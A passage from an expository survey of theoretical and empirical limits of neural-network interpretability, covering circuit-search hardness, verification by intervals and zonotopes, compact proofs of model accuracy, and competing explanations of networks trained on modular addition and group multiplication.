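The columns differ in the first row because checking a candidate circuit on one input takes a single run, while checking it on every setting of n binary inputs takes 2ⁿ runs unless some shortcut exists. The single-input version is NP-complete, so researchers can translate it into a standard logic problem that has good solvers. The version for all inputs probably has no efficient translation of this kind. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap partly explains why circuits that pass tests on a dataset often fail elsewhere.

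The search for a sufficient circuit can be hard even when the network is shallow and the circuit is small. It remains fixed-parameter intractable even if the network's depth, number of inputs and outputs, and largest weight and bias all count as parameters together with the circuit's depth, width and size. The search is fixed-parameter tractable relative to the total number of neurons, n, but only because an algorithm can then try all 2ⁿ subsets of neurons.

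Approximation doesn't fully solve the problem either. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, polynomial-time algorithms cannot approximate the size of the smallest sufficient circuit arbitrarily closely. This leaves open whether such an algorithm could guarantee a circuit at most, say, twice as large as necessary. In an earlier paper, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), they argue on similar grounds against the popular idea that being able to observe and change every unit of a network is a shortcut to understanding it.

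### Finding a clique by finding a circuit

Adolfi and colleagues prove that circuit search is NP-hard by turning any Clique question into a question about circuits. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find cliques quickly.

Take a graph with nodes A, B, C and D and edges AB, AC, BC and CD, and suppose we want to know whether three of its nodes are all connected to each other. We build a network as follows:

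1. A single input neuron feeds one neuron for each node, with weight 1.
2. Each edge has a neuron that adds up the values of its two nodes, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. On input 1, it is active only if both node neurons are present.
3. The output neuron adds up the edge neurons and subtracts 2. It returns 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise, so it needs at least three active edges.
4. On input 1, the whole network has four active edges and returns 1. We now ask for a sufficient circuit with at most eight neurons.

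The input and output neurons fill two of the eight places and three edge neurons fill another three, leaving room for three node neurons.

| Edges kept | Nodes needed | Neurons in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| AB, AC, BC | A, B, C | 8 |
| AB, BC, CD | A, B, C, D | 9 |

Three edges can join three nodes only if every pair is connected, so an eight-neuron circuit exists exactly when the graph contains a triangle. For a clique of k nodes, the output neuron subtracts k(k − 1)/2 − 1, and the circuit may have k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons.

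However large the graph, the network has only four layers and two possible inputs, and all its weights are 0 or 1. On input 0, the network and all of its circuits return 0, so the same construction covers the search for a circuit that is correct on every input. The problem is hard because there are so many possible circuits, even if each one is trivial to test.

### What a quicker search gives up

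Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find with a binary search. The neurons can be deleted in any fixed order. The output is right when none are deleted and wrong when all are, so at least one deletion must change it from right to wrong. If the output is still right after half the deletions, there is such a deletion in the second half. Otherwise, there is one in the first half. Repeated halving finds one in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The neurons left just before that deletion form the circuit, and removing the next neuron in the order makes its output wrong.

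*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to show how much weaker this is than true minimality. The network outputs the XOR of six components. Component v1 returns the input x2, v2 and v3 both return x1, v4 and v5 both return x1 XOR x2, and v6 always returns 0. The equal pairs cancel, so the network returns x2.

| Circuit | Strongest standard it meets |
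|---|---|
| All six components | Quasi-minimal: deleting v1 changes the output, but deleting v6 does not |
| v1, v2, v3 | Locally minimal: deleting any one component changes the output, but deleting v2 and v3 together does not |
| v2, v4 | Minimal: no deletion preserves the output, but a smaller circuit exists |
| v1 | Minimum |

Some popular circuit-finding programs delete one component at a time as long as the behaviour persists. Adolfi and colleagues point out that these programs run in polynomial time, so they are unlikely to solve the hard problems, but they are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why researchers often get useful circuits with unnecessary parts.

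Hadad and colleagues prove that deleting one component at a time ends with a minimal circuit if the standard of faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that a faithful circuit stays faithful when we add components to it. The XOR network violates this condition, since v1 alone is faithful but v1 and v2 together are not.

Some questions about redundancy are also feasible to answer. Suppose a researcher suspects that a group of 20 neurons doesn't matter for a particular output. Testing every subset of the group takes about a million runs, however large the rest of the network is. The running time grows exponentially only with the size of the group, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable.

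### Which models are easier to question?

Barceló and colleagues compare classes of models by how hard it is to compute answers to questions about their decisions. The models make yes-or-no decisions from yes-or-no features. A perceptron decides by comparing a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. A decision diagram tests one feature at a time and never tests the same feature twice before reaching a decision. Decision trees are a special case of decision diagrams.

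| Question about one decision | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features reverse it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do the values of some k features guarantee it? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Do the values of these particular features guarantee it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
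| If only some features are known, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A coNP-complete problem is as hard as an NP-complete one, but the quick check is for a counterexample, which here would be a way of filling in the other features that reverses the decision. The class #P contains counting problems, and the hardest of them are at least as hard as NP-complete problems.

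Questions about a perceptron's decisions are easy to answer because each feature contributes independently. Suppose a perceptron outputs "yes" if 3x1 + 2x2 + x3 is at least 2.5, and all three features are 1. The sum is 6. Changing x1, the feature with the largest weight, to 0 lowers the sum to 3, which is still a "yes". Changing x2 to 0 as well lowers it to 1, so the smallest change that reverses the decision involves two features. In a multilayer perceptron, the effect of one feature can depend on the others, so no fixed ranking of the features can be relied on to find the smallest change.

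The results support the common view that linear models and trees are easier to interpret than neural networks, but they don't establish whether linear models are easier to interpret than trees. Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision is NP-complete even for decision trees. Counting is easy for trees but hard for perceptrons, although a fast algorithm can approximate the count.

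Under an additional unproven assumption, and with limited precision for the weights, finding a few input changes that reverse a decision is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. But Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a small set of features that guarantees a decision is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that computational complexity is only a proxy for interpretability. A computer can quickly answer questions about a perceptron with a million features, but nobody could take in all its weights.

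### Does Rice's theorem make neural networks unknowable?

People often use Rice's theorem to argue that fully understanding a neural network is mathematically impossible, not just impractical. The theorem, from 1953, is about programs in languages that can express any computation. If some programs have a particular property of what they do, such as printing an insult, and others lack it, then no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

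No algorithm can always detect whether a program will print an insult. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P without showing its output and then prints an insult. The new program prints the insult if and only if P eventually stops. We could then use the algorithm to determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

This argument relies on programs being able to run forever and use unlimited memory, so it doesn't apply to a fixed network on inputs of limited length. A network with fixed weights and finite numerical precision performs a limited number of steps on each of finitely many inputs. We could in principle run it on all of them and list the outputs, so any question about its input–output behaviour is decidable.

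In practice, the list would be far too long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, inputs of exactly ten tokens. At a billion runs per second, checking them all would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years. It may therefore be true that no one will ever fully account for a large model's behaviour, but the reason would be that the problem is intractable rather than undecidable.

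Rice's theorem may become relevant again if a model runs in a loop with memory that can grow without limit, because such a system may be able to run any program. Even then, the theorem only rules out any method that works for all such systems. It doesn't rule out a proof that a particular system has a particular property.

Listing every input is also only the crudest method. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies whether a model needs all of its input variables. Checking that one variable can be dropped without changing any decision is coNP-complete in general, but a model's structure can make it easy. Simas gives the example of a decision tree that classifies digits. It divides an image into 16 blocks with four possible values each, which allows about 4.3 billion images, but each leaf of the tree gives one prediction for a whole box of images.

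Dropping a block changes a decision if two leaves with different predictions contain images that match on all the remaining blocks. Comparing the leaves therefore shows whether dropping a block changes any decision across all 4.3 billion possible images, without running the classifier on each one. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks were enough to preserve every prediction, but preserving the predictions for all possible images takes 15. A neural network doesn't come with a list of leaves, so researchers would first have to find some structure that serves the same purpose.

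### Are trained networks easier?

The hardness proofs use networks whose connections encode a graph, so these networks may be a poor guide to trained ones. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but argue that the evidence so far is against this, since existing methods often return unfaithful or inconsistent circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites one example, in which the circuits from a common method change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts.

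Such failures are weak evidence of intractability. The method may be poor, or the network may contain several good circuits, which would make it easier to find one.

Adolfi and colleagues also argue that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve their hard problems correctly in all but a small number of cases. The full set of cases includes every possible network of a given size, so an algorithm could fail on many of them and still succeed on the small share that training produces.

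Hadad and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the search can be manageable in small trained networks. They looked for circuits in image classifiers and used verification software to prove that each circuit's output stayed close to the network's throughout a region of inputs. On a standard set of small photographs, this took about 50 minutes per circuit, compared with 0.2 seconds for a search that only tested sampled inputs. The proven circuits averaged 19 filters (the units of an image network), compared with 16 for circuits from the sampling search. Fewer than half of the circuits from the sampling search stayed close enough to the network's output throughout the region.

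They also tested how close their circuits were to the smallest possible size by searching for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The smallest selection that includes a component from each blocking set therefore gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. Finding this selection is itself an NP-complete problem, but modern solvers often manage it. In some runs, the circuit found by deleting one component at a time was the same size as this selection, which proves that no faithful circuit could be smaller. Verification software can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, so these tests provide little evidence of how the computation required grows with model size.

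*MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a program that removes connections from a model. The trained program found faithful circuits for twelve behaviours, and then for new behaviours without a new search, which suggests that the circuits have a common structure. But the hardness results are about circuits of limited size, and a faithful circuit isn't necessarily small.

The most convincing evidence that trained networks are easier than the worst case would be a measurable property that stays small as the networks grow, and an algorithm whose running time increases steeply only with that property. Researchers could also time exact solvers on trained networks, random networks and networks built from Clique problems, all at increasing sizes. If the running time grew slowly only for the trained networks, training would probably be creating structure that helps the search. To show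 that trained networks are as hard as the worst case, researchers would have to prove that training on realistic tasks can itself produce the hard cases.

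## Can an explanation be turned into a guarantee about behaviour?

Researchers usually check a circuit or an algorithm on a sample of inputs, and the network may behave differently on the rest. A proof covers every input in a stated set. To write one, researchers have to account for everything their description leaves out, and they must assume that each omitted part does as much damage as possible unless they can show it is harmless.

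A description that loses information can support some guarantees and not others. Suppose we describe the hidden layer of the small network with output h1 − 2h2 only by the sum s = h1 + h2. Neither neuron can be negative, so the output ranges from −2s, when all the activity is in h2, to s, when it is all in h1. From s alone we can't determine the output, but we can prove that it never exceeds s. We can't prove that it stays above −s, even if h2 happens to be zero on every input that matters.

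*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) compares proofs about a model's performance with ablation, the usual way of testing an explanation. In ablation, researchers replace the unexplained parts of the model with zeros or averages. A proof in effect replaces them with whatever values make the model perform worst.

### Describing each neuron by its range

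Interval analysis describes each neuron only by the lowest and highest values it might take. It starts with a range for each input and works forwards with a few rules:

- The sum of a number in [a, b] and a number in [c, d] lies in [a + c, b + d].
- Multiplying by −1 turns [a, b] into [−b, −a].
- ReLU turns [a, b] into [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)].

The true output always lies within the final range. If that whole range is positive, for example, the network gives a positive output on every input in the starting range. Computing the final range takes little more work than running the network once.

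The final range can be much too wide. If x lies in [0, 1], ReLU(x) also lies in [0, 1], and −ReLU(x) lies in [−1, 0]. Interval analysis therefore gives [−1, 1] for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), although the result is always 0. The ranges don't record that the two copies of ReLU(x) are the same number, so the analysis allows the first to be 1 while the second is 0.

No better rule for combining ranges could fix this. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(1 − x) also subtracts one number with range [0, 1] from another, but it equals 2x − 1, which takes every value from −1 to 1. A rule that uses only the ranges must give both expressions the same result, which has to be [−1, 1].

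### Three points that defeat interval analysis

One could hope to avoid the problem by training networks that suit interval analysis. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that this can't fully succeed even for three points on a line. The network should give a negative output at −2 and 2 and a positive output at 0. Ideally, it should also classify every input around each point correctly, up to the midpoints at −1 and 1. The network

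f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1 − |x|

does this for every radius below 1. But for inputs from −r to r, interval analysis gives each ReLU term the range [0, r] and the output the range [1 − 2r, 1]. This proves that the output is positive only if r is below 0.5.

Mirman and colleagues show that no feed-forward ReLU network, however deep or wide, lets interval analysis prove the right answer for every radius below 1:

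1. Suppose such a network exists. Its output is positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it is 0 at both −1 and 1.
2. Whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two inputs, there is a smaller box strictly inside the box they span for which interval analysis already includes that output in its range. This is the paper's central theorem.
3. Some interval [a, b] strictly between −1 and 1 therefore has an output range that includes 0.
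4. A radius r slightly below 1 gives an interval [−r, r] that contains [a, b]. Its output range includes 0 as well, so interval analysis can't prove that the output is positive there.

This obstruction applies only to proofs that reach the midpoints. Mirman and colleagues cite earlier theorems showing that networks can approximate continuous functions while keeping their interval ranges nearly exact. A suitable network therefore exists for any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.99.

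Their other impossibility theorem covers fixed radii, but only for networks with one hidden layer. It uses points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels that alternate between −1 and 1. For any radius α up to 1, interval analysis can't prove that such a network classifies 2/α (rounded up) + 5 or more of these points correctly at that radius. That rules out a proof for 9 or more points at a radius of 0.5, and for 25 or more at a radius of 0.1.

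The network needs neurons that bend its output up or down at each change of label. Many of these neurons are active together at one end of the row, where their steep upward and downward slopes largely cancel. Interval analysis adds up the sizes of the slopes and ignores this cancellation, so the range it computes grows with the number of points. A network with a single hidden layer can classify all the points correctly at every radius below 1, but a description by ranges loses too much information to prove that it does.

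Mirman and colleagues offer their theorems as an explanation for the gap between provable and ordinary accuracy. At the time, the best networks gave provably correct answers on about 60% of images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, while ordinary networks classified over 95% correctly. The theorems can explain only part of this gap, because image tests use a small fixed radius and deep networks.

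### Keeping track of shared causes

Richer methods record how neurons vary together. Ladner and Althoff use zonotopes, which represent every number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. If x lies in [0, 1], it is written as 0.5 + 0.5β, where β is one of these unknowns. ReLU leaves x unchanged because x is never negative, so both copies of ReLU(x) are 0.5 + 0.5β, and their difference is exactly 0.

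When the input to a ReLU may be positive or negative, zonotope analysis replaces the function with a straight line and an error term. For x between −r and r, ReLU(x) becomes x/2 + r/4 and ReLU(−x) becomes −x/2 + r/4, each with an error of at most ±r/4. When we add them, the x terms cancel and leave a number between 0 and r. The output of 1 − |x| therefore lies between 1 − r and 1. This is the exact range, and it proves that the output is positive for every radius below 1. Around −2 and 2, x keeps the same sign, so the calculation has no error. The three-point task, which is impossible for interval analysis, is therefore possible for zonotopes even with this very simple network.

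Zonotopes can still lose information through the error terms. If x lies in [−1, 1] and two copies of ReLU(x) get separate error terms, the computed range for their difference is [−0.5, 0.5], although the true difference is 0. Exact verification is NP-hard, so methods for large networks generally leave some true properties unproven.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Zonotopes can be applied to any network without any knowledge of how it works. Gross and colleagues instead asked whether an explanation of a particular network could shorten a proof about it. They trained small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, on Max-of-K, the task of returning the largest of K numbers. In the main experiments, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63. They trained 151 models from different random starting points, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

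The models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The order of the numbers has little effect.

Each proof consists of a program that reads a model's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any model of this design, the number never exceeds that model's true accuracy. Running the program takes up most of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of calculations the program performs. They wrote 102 proof strategies, and the table shows average results for five.

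| Proof strategy | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic: check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic: also bound some components separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining the bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with cheaper approximations of two components | 2 million | 28.3% |

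The cubic proof works because an attention head takes a weighted average. In the sequence 12, 7, 40, 25, the largest number is 40 and the last is 25. If the model returns 40 whenever the other two positions both contain 12 or both contain 7, it also returns 40 when they contain one of each. The proof therefore only needs to cover each combination of a largest number, a last number and one other number, instead of all 16.8 million sequences.

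The shorter proofs can't go through all these combinations, so they bound parts of the model separately. This can repeat the mistake of interval analysis. Suppose the margin by which the right answer wins is −10y + (10y + z), where y and z are each 0 or 1. The lowest possible margin is 0, but minimising the two terms separately gives −10 for the first (with y = 1) and 0 for the second (with y = 0 and z = 0), for a total of −10.

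The trick in the table is to move the second term's average over z, which is 10y + 0.5, into the first term. The terms become 0.5 and z − 0.5, and their minimums add up to 0, the correct answer. The trick helps when a component depends strongly on one variable and only weakly on another, and researchers need to understand the model to know where that is true. In the sub-cubic proof, it doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

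Guarantees also tended to be better when the explanation matched the model more closely. Some proofs treat the attention scores as depending on a single direction, which represents the size of the number. This approximation is closer for some models than for others. Among proofs of the same type, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for models that fit the approximation better. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, closeness of fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy.

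The same strategies work for longer sequences. With 20 numbers, the cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. Running a model on every possible input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

### Small errors without structure

Proofs that take little compute become useless when many small errors might add up. In the Max-of-K models, the matrix that determines how much attention each number receives is a product of several others. Its main direction is about 620 times as strong as the next, so ignoring the other directions causes little error, but multiplying out the matrices takes time.

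Simplifying each matrix before multiplying could shorten the proof, but each simplification leaves a small remainder. Gross and colleagues had no explanation of how these remainders combine, so they had to assume the worst case. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing about accuracy.

Such bounds grow quickly with depth. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 numbers with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and each number has an error of size e. If the signs of the errors are random, the total error is typically about e. If every error has the same sign as its weight, the total is 10e. A proof that assumes the worst case at each of three such layers gives a bound of 1,000e, while the typical error remains about e.

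Gross and colleagues call these errors structureless and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't build up. If so, even a very good explanation of the main mechanism would not give a short proof. They base this conjecture on small models and have not proved it.

### Opening up an MLP

The Max-of-K models have no MLP, which is usually the harder part to simplify. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to transformers with a ReLU MLP. These models add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 59. Other researchers have applied compact proofs to networks that compute group operations.

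Earlier researchers had found that the MLP doubles the frequency of the waves that represent its inputs, but they showed this by running it on every input. Such a check proves what the MLP does without explaining how. Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. For a wave of frequency k, input numbers a and b, and a candidate answer c,

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

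where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron handles one value of φ and contributes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve.

This turns bounding the MLP's error into a numerical integration problem. The part of the curve that needs bounding has a slope of at most 2. For one frequency in the paper's main model, neighbouring neurons are 0.054 apart on average. Within a rectangle of that width, centred on its neuron, the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2 × 0.027 = 0.054. Adding up these errors takes time proportional to the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers, and doesn't require running the MLP on every pair of inputs.

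Yip and colleagues count a bound as non-vacuous if the error is smaller than the average size of the integral. This standard is weak, but the MLP could easily have failed it if the explanation had been wrong. They confirmed that the interpretation also holds for 150 other models.

### Bounding the gap between a model and its replacement

For language models, researchers often read their explanations from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders, so a guarantee has to cover the difference between these replacements and the model. Ladner and Althoff define this difference for a set of activations 𝓗 at one layer. An SAE is δ-equivalent to the model on 𝓗 if, for every activation H in the set,

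‖H − SAE(H)‖∞ ≤ δ,

and a transcoder is δ-equivalent if

‖MLP(H) − TC(H)‖∞ ≤ δ.

‖·‖∞ is the largest difference in any single coordinate. A small δ rules out a large error on any input or coordinate, whereas an average error can be small despite large errors on a few of them.

The set is a box in the space of the layer's activations. In each coordinate, it runs from the lowest to the highest value recorded across paraphrases of a sentence. The box also contains combinations of values that no paraphrase produces, so the criterion is stricter than agreement on real text.

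They bound the smallest valid δ from below by searching for the worst activation in the box, and from above by a proof with zonotopes. The proof runs the MLP and the transcoder on the same unknowns and subtracts one output from the other, so that what they have in common can cancel. The median time per sentence and layer was about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

In GPT-2, they could prove a δ below 1 for the SAE at layer 1, which is similar to how much paraphrasing changes the model's own activations. The gap widened in later layers, as it did in the other language models they tested. The lower limit rose along with the upper one, so the increase doesn't just reflect weaker proofs. But δ is an absolute difference, and activations in the residual stream often grow from layer to layer, so some of the increase may come from larger activations.

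Ladner and Althoff then retrained the GPT-2 SAE at layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the difference over the whole box. This lowered the proven δ by roughly 90%, and the average number of active features on ordinary sentences fell from 74 to 14. The median δ was still about 50, even though for a typical sentence the paraphrases had moved the activations by no more than about 0.7 in any coordinate. For a quarter of the sentences, δ was above 870. In a separate test with very small boxes of equal size, retraining made the median bound nearly three times worse.

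A small δ doesn't guarantee that the same features stay active. To check which features must stay active, Ladner and Althoff calculated the range of each feature's value before the activation function. A feature certainly stays among the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest value. Only 2 or 3 of the original top 20 passed this test. More may stay in the top 20 in practice, because the test assumes that all competing features can reach their highest values at once.

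Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number partly to the model, which changes its prediction on 21% of minor paraphrases. The test can't show how much of the change comes from the model and how much from the SAE.

Each of these guarantees covers one layer, and each layer has its own box. To cover the whole model, Ladner and Althoff propose proving that every output from one layer's box falls inside the next layer's box. Their boxes are still too small for this. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, the box would have to be about five times larger, and larger boxes give weaker bounds.

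Hadad and colleagues' method can certify that a circuit in an image classifier still agrees with the model when the activations outside the circuit vary anywhere within a continuous range.

### Are average-case guarantees fairer?

Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical effect of structureless errors instead of assuming the worst case. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) develop a method of this kind in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. It uses an MLP's weights to estimate the average output over random inputs, without running the network on any of them.

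The method describes each layer's activations by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the activations depart from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The method calculates how each layer changes the cumulants up to a chosen order and ignores the rest.

Covariances preserve some of the information that ranges lose. For two copies A and B of ReLU(x),

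Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B) = 0,

because the covariance of two identical variables is their variance. The means also cancel, so exact means and covariances are enough to show that the difference is always 0. However, Wu and colleagues only approximate the covariance between different neurons. The approximation works well in wide random networks, where different neurons are typically only weakly correlated, but it can leave an error for exact copies like A and B.

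Wu and colleagues prove that for wide networks of fixed depth, and a small enough required error, the best version of their method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions, but the method also worked well on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In some cases it was over 100 times more accurate than sampling with the same computation. They conjecture that the error increases with the ratio of depth to width.

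Estimates based on a model's weights have a greater advantage over sampling when the event is rarer, because they don't require a sampled example of it. If a model does something dangerous on one input in a million, 10,000 random samples have only about a 1% chance of including one of those inputs.

"Average-case" can refer to the inputs or to the errors that a method leaves out:

| Method | Inputs covered | Treatment of what is left out |
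|---|---|---|
| Interval analysis and zonotopes | Every input in a region | Worst case |
| Gross and colleagues' proofs | Average accuracy over all inputs | Worst case |
| Ladner and Althoff's bounds | Every activation in a box | Worst case |
| Wu and colleagues' estimates | Average over random inputs | Small on average across networks with random weights |

A compact proof of 95.3% accuracy still allows the model to be wrong on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences. That may be enough for someone who wants to know how well the model usually works, but if an opponent can choose the inputs, a guarantee has to cover every one.

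An average-case estimate often seems a fairer way to judge an explanation than a worst-case bound, which can penalise a correct account of the main mechanism for errors that never add up in the same direction. But Wu and colleagues' theorem covers networks with independent random weights, and training makes weights depend on one another. Training could also make errors add up in ways that are very unlikely in a random network. Researchers can check estimates of common behaviour against samples, but they can't easily do this for rare behaviour, where such estimates are most attractive.

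## How does a failed description narrow the search for a better one?

An obstruction result holds only under its assumptions, so changing any one of them might avoid it. Researchers can restrict the models, enrich the description, allow fewer maps between the network and the description, accept a weaker standard, or ask a narrower question, though each option has a drawback.

| Way out | Result | Method | Price |
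|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the models | SHAP scores are uninformative about trees of unlimited depth | Use trees of limited depth | The tree may be less accurate |
| Enrich the description | Interval analysis can't verify the three-point task right up to the midpoints | Use zonotopes, which track how numbers vary together | More computation |
| Restrict the maps | Under a few assumptions, unrestricted alignment maps match any algorithm to any network that solves the task | Search only linear maps | The search can miss variables with a non-linear code |
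| Weaken the standard | Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard | Find a quasi-minimal circuit by binary search | Unnecessary neurons may remain |
| Narrow the question | SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't reliably show whether an output rises or falls nearby | Run the model on the nearby inputs that matter | The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features |

Changing an assumption helps only if the proof depends on it. For example, SHAP still fails when there is a limit on how fast the output can change, but the theorem behind LEACE doesn't cover even a single layer of ReLU neurons.

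Even then, breaking a proof of failure doesn't prove success. The new description needs its own theorem or experiment.

Experiments can also narrow the search by showing what a description leaves out. The best-documented case is a series of papers on small networks that learn modular addition or group multiplication. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers proposed at least six accounts of how these networks work, often for the same task and architecture.

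### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, where the modulus is 12, 10 + 3 is 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with a modulus of 113. The training data contained 30% of all pairs of numbers. The network memorised these quickly, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

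In their account, the network converts each number a into an angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/113, and stores its sine and cosine. The attention and MLP layers then add the angles with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

Finally, each candidate answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

A single value of w would separate the answers poorly. If w is 2π/113, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network mainly uses five values of w, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 2π/113. If all five are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total and its neighbours score about −2.

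The evidence for this account looked strong. Waves with these five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) then trained two versions of a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other gave every token the same fixed attention. Both arranged the numbers in circles. However, the trigonometric identities multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, and fixed attention can only add or average the two inputs.

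"The Clock and the Pizza" calls Nanda and colleagues' algorithm for modular addition the clock, and tests for it using output gradients. If a network uses the clock, small changes to the embeddings of the inputs a and b should generally affect the output differently. In the model with fixed attention, the gradients with respect to the two embeddings were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.33 in the model with ordinary attention.

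Zhong and colleagues proposed that the fixed-attention model uses another algorithm, which they called the pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle:

½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The direction of the midpoint gives half the sum, but it may be off by half a turn. Doubling the angle removes this ambiguity. On a clock with 12 at 0° and 30° for each hour, the midpoint between 10 and 3 is at 15°. Doubling this gives 30°, the position of 1. A network can do the doubling with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

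Unlike the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm has trouble adding numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 9 and 3 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint between 8 and 2, although the sums are 12 and 10. A pizza network should therefore be less confident when it adds two numbers that are nearly opposite, and the fixed-attention model showed this pattern. Its accuracy was 33% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles and 91% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

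With a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in this model's outputs, while the clock formula explained 75%. A formula for the wrong algorithm can therefore explain most of the variance in a network's outputs. The circular embeddings did not show which algorithm the model used either, since both algorithms start from them.

### Two accounts of shuffling

A group is a set of operations that we can combine and undo. Turning a clock hand by whole hours gives one group, and the 120 ways of shuffling five cards give another. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed one algorithm for all finite groups, with the clock as a special case. Their main network takes two shuffles, a and b, and must output the single shuffle ab that has the same effect as doing both.

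The algorithm uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to each operation so that combining operations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. In this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them to get the matrix for ab. It then scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for ab combined with the reverse of c. If c is correct, ab and the reverse of c cancel, leaving the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For a clock, the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)).

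Two representations accounted for about 85% of the variance in the network's output scores, and removing the other 15% did not change its loss. Networks with different random starting points used different representations. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a general algorithm but differ in the details.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same architecture and task. They found no matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number showing whether a shuffle is even or odd. They argued that the neurons instead respond to where individual cards end up.

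Suppose we apply shuffle R and then shuffle L, and want to know whether the card in place 5 ends up in place 1. We need to know only where R puts this card and which place L takes a card from to fill place 1. If these are the same place, the answer is yes. One neuron in Stander and colleagues' account encodes the two facts like this:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if R moves the card here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
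| Value if L fills place 1 from here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The neuron adds the two values, and the sum is zero exactly when the places match. ReLU also returns zero for negative sums, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect all the mismatches. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of starting and final places, and the answers together identify the shuffle.

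All shuffles that move the card from place 5 to the same place form a coset. Across 228 networks trained on shuffles of five or six items, Stander and colleagues found that the great majority of neurons had almost constant values within each coset of some kind. They also tested predictions that follow from the coset account:

- Reversing the sign of one shuffle's values should stop matching places from cancelling. It reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both signs changed nothing.
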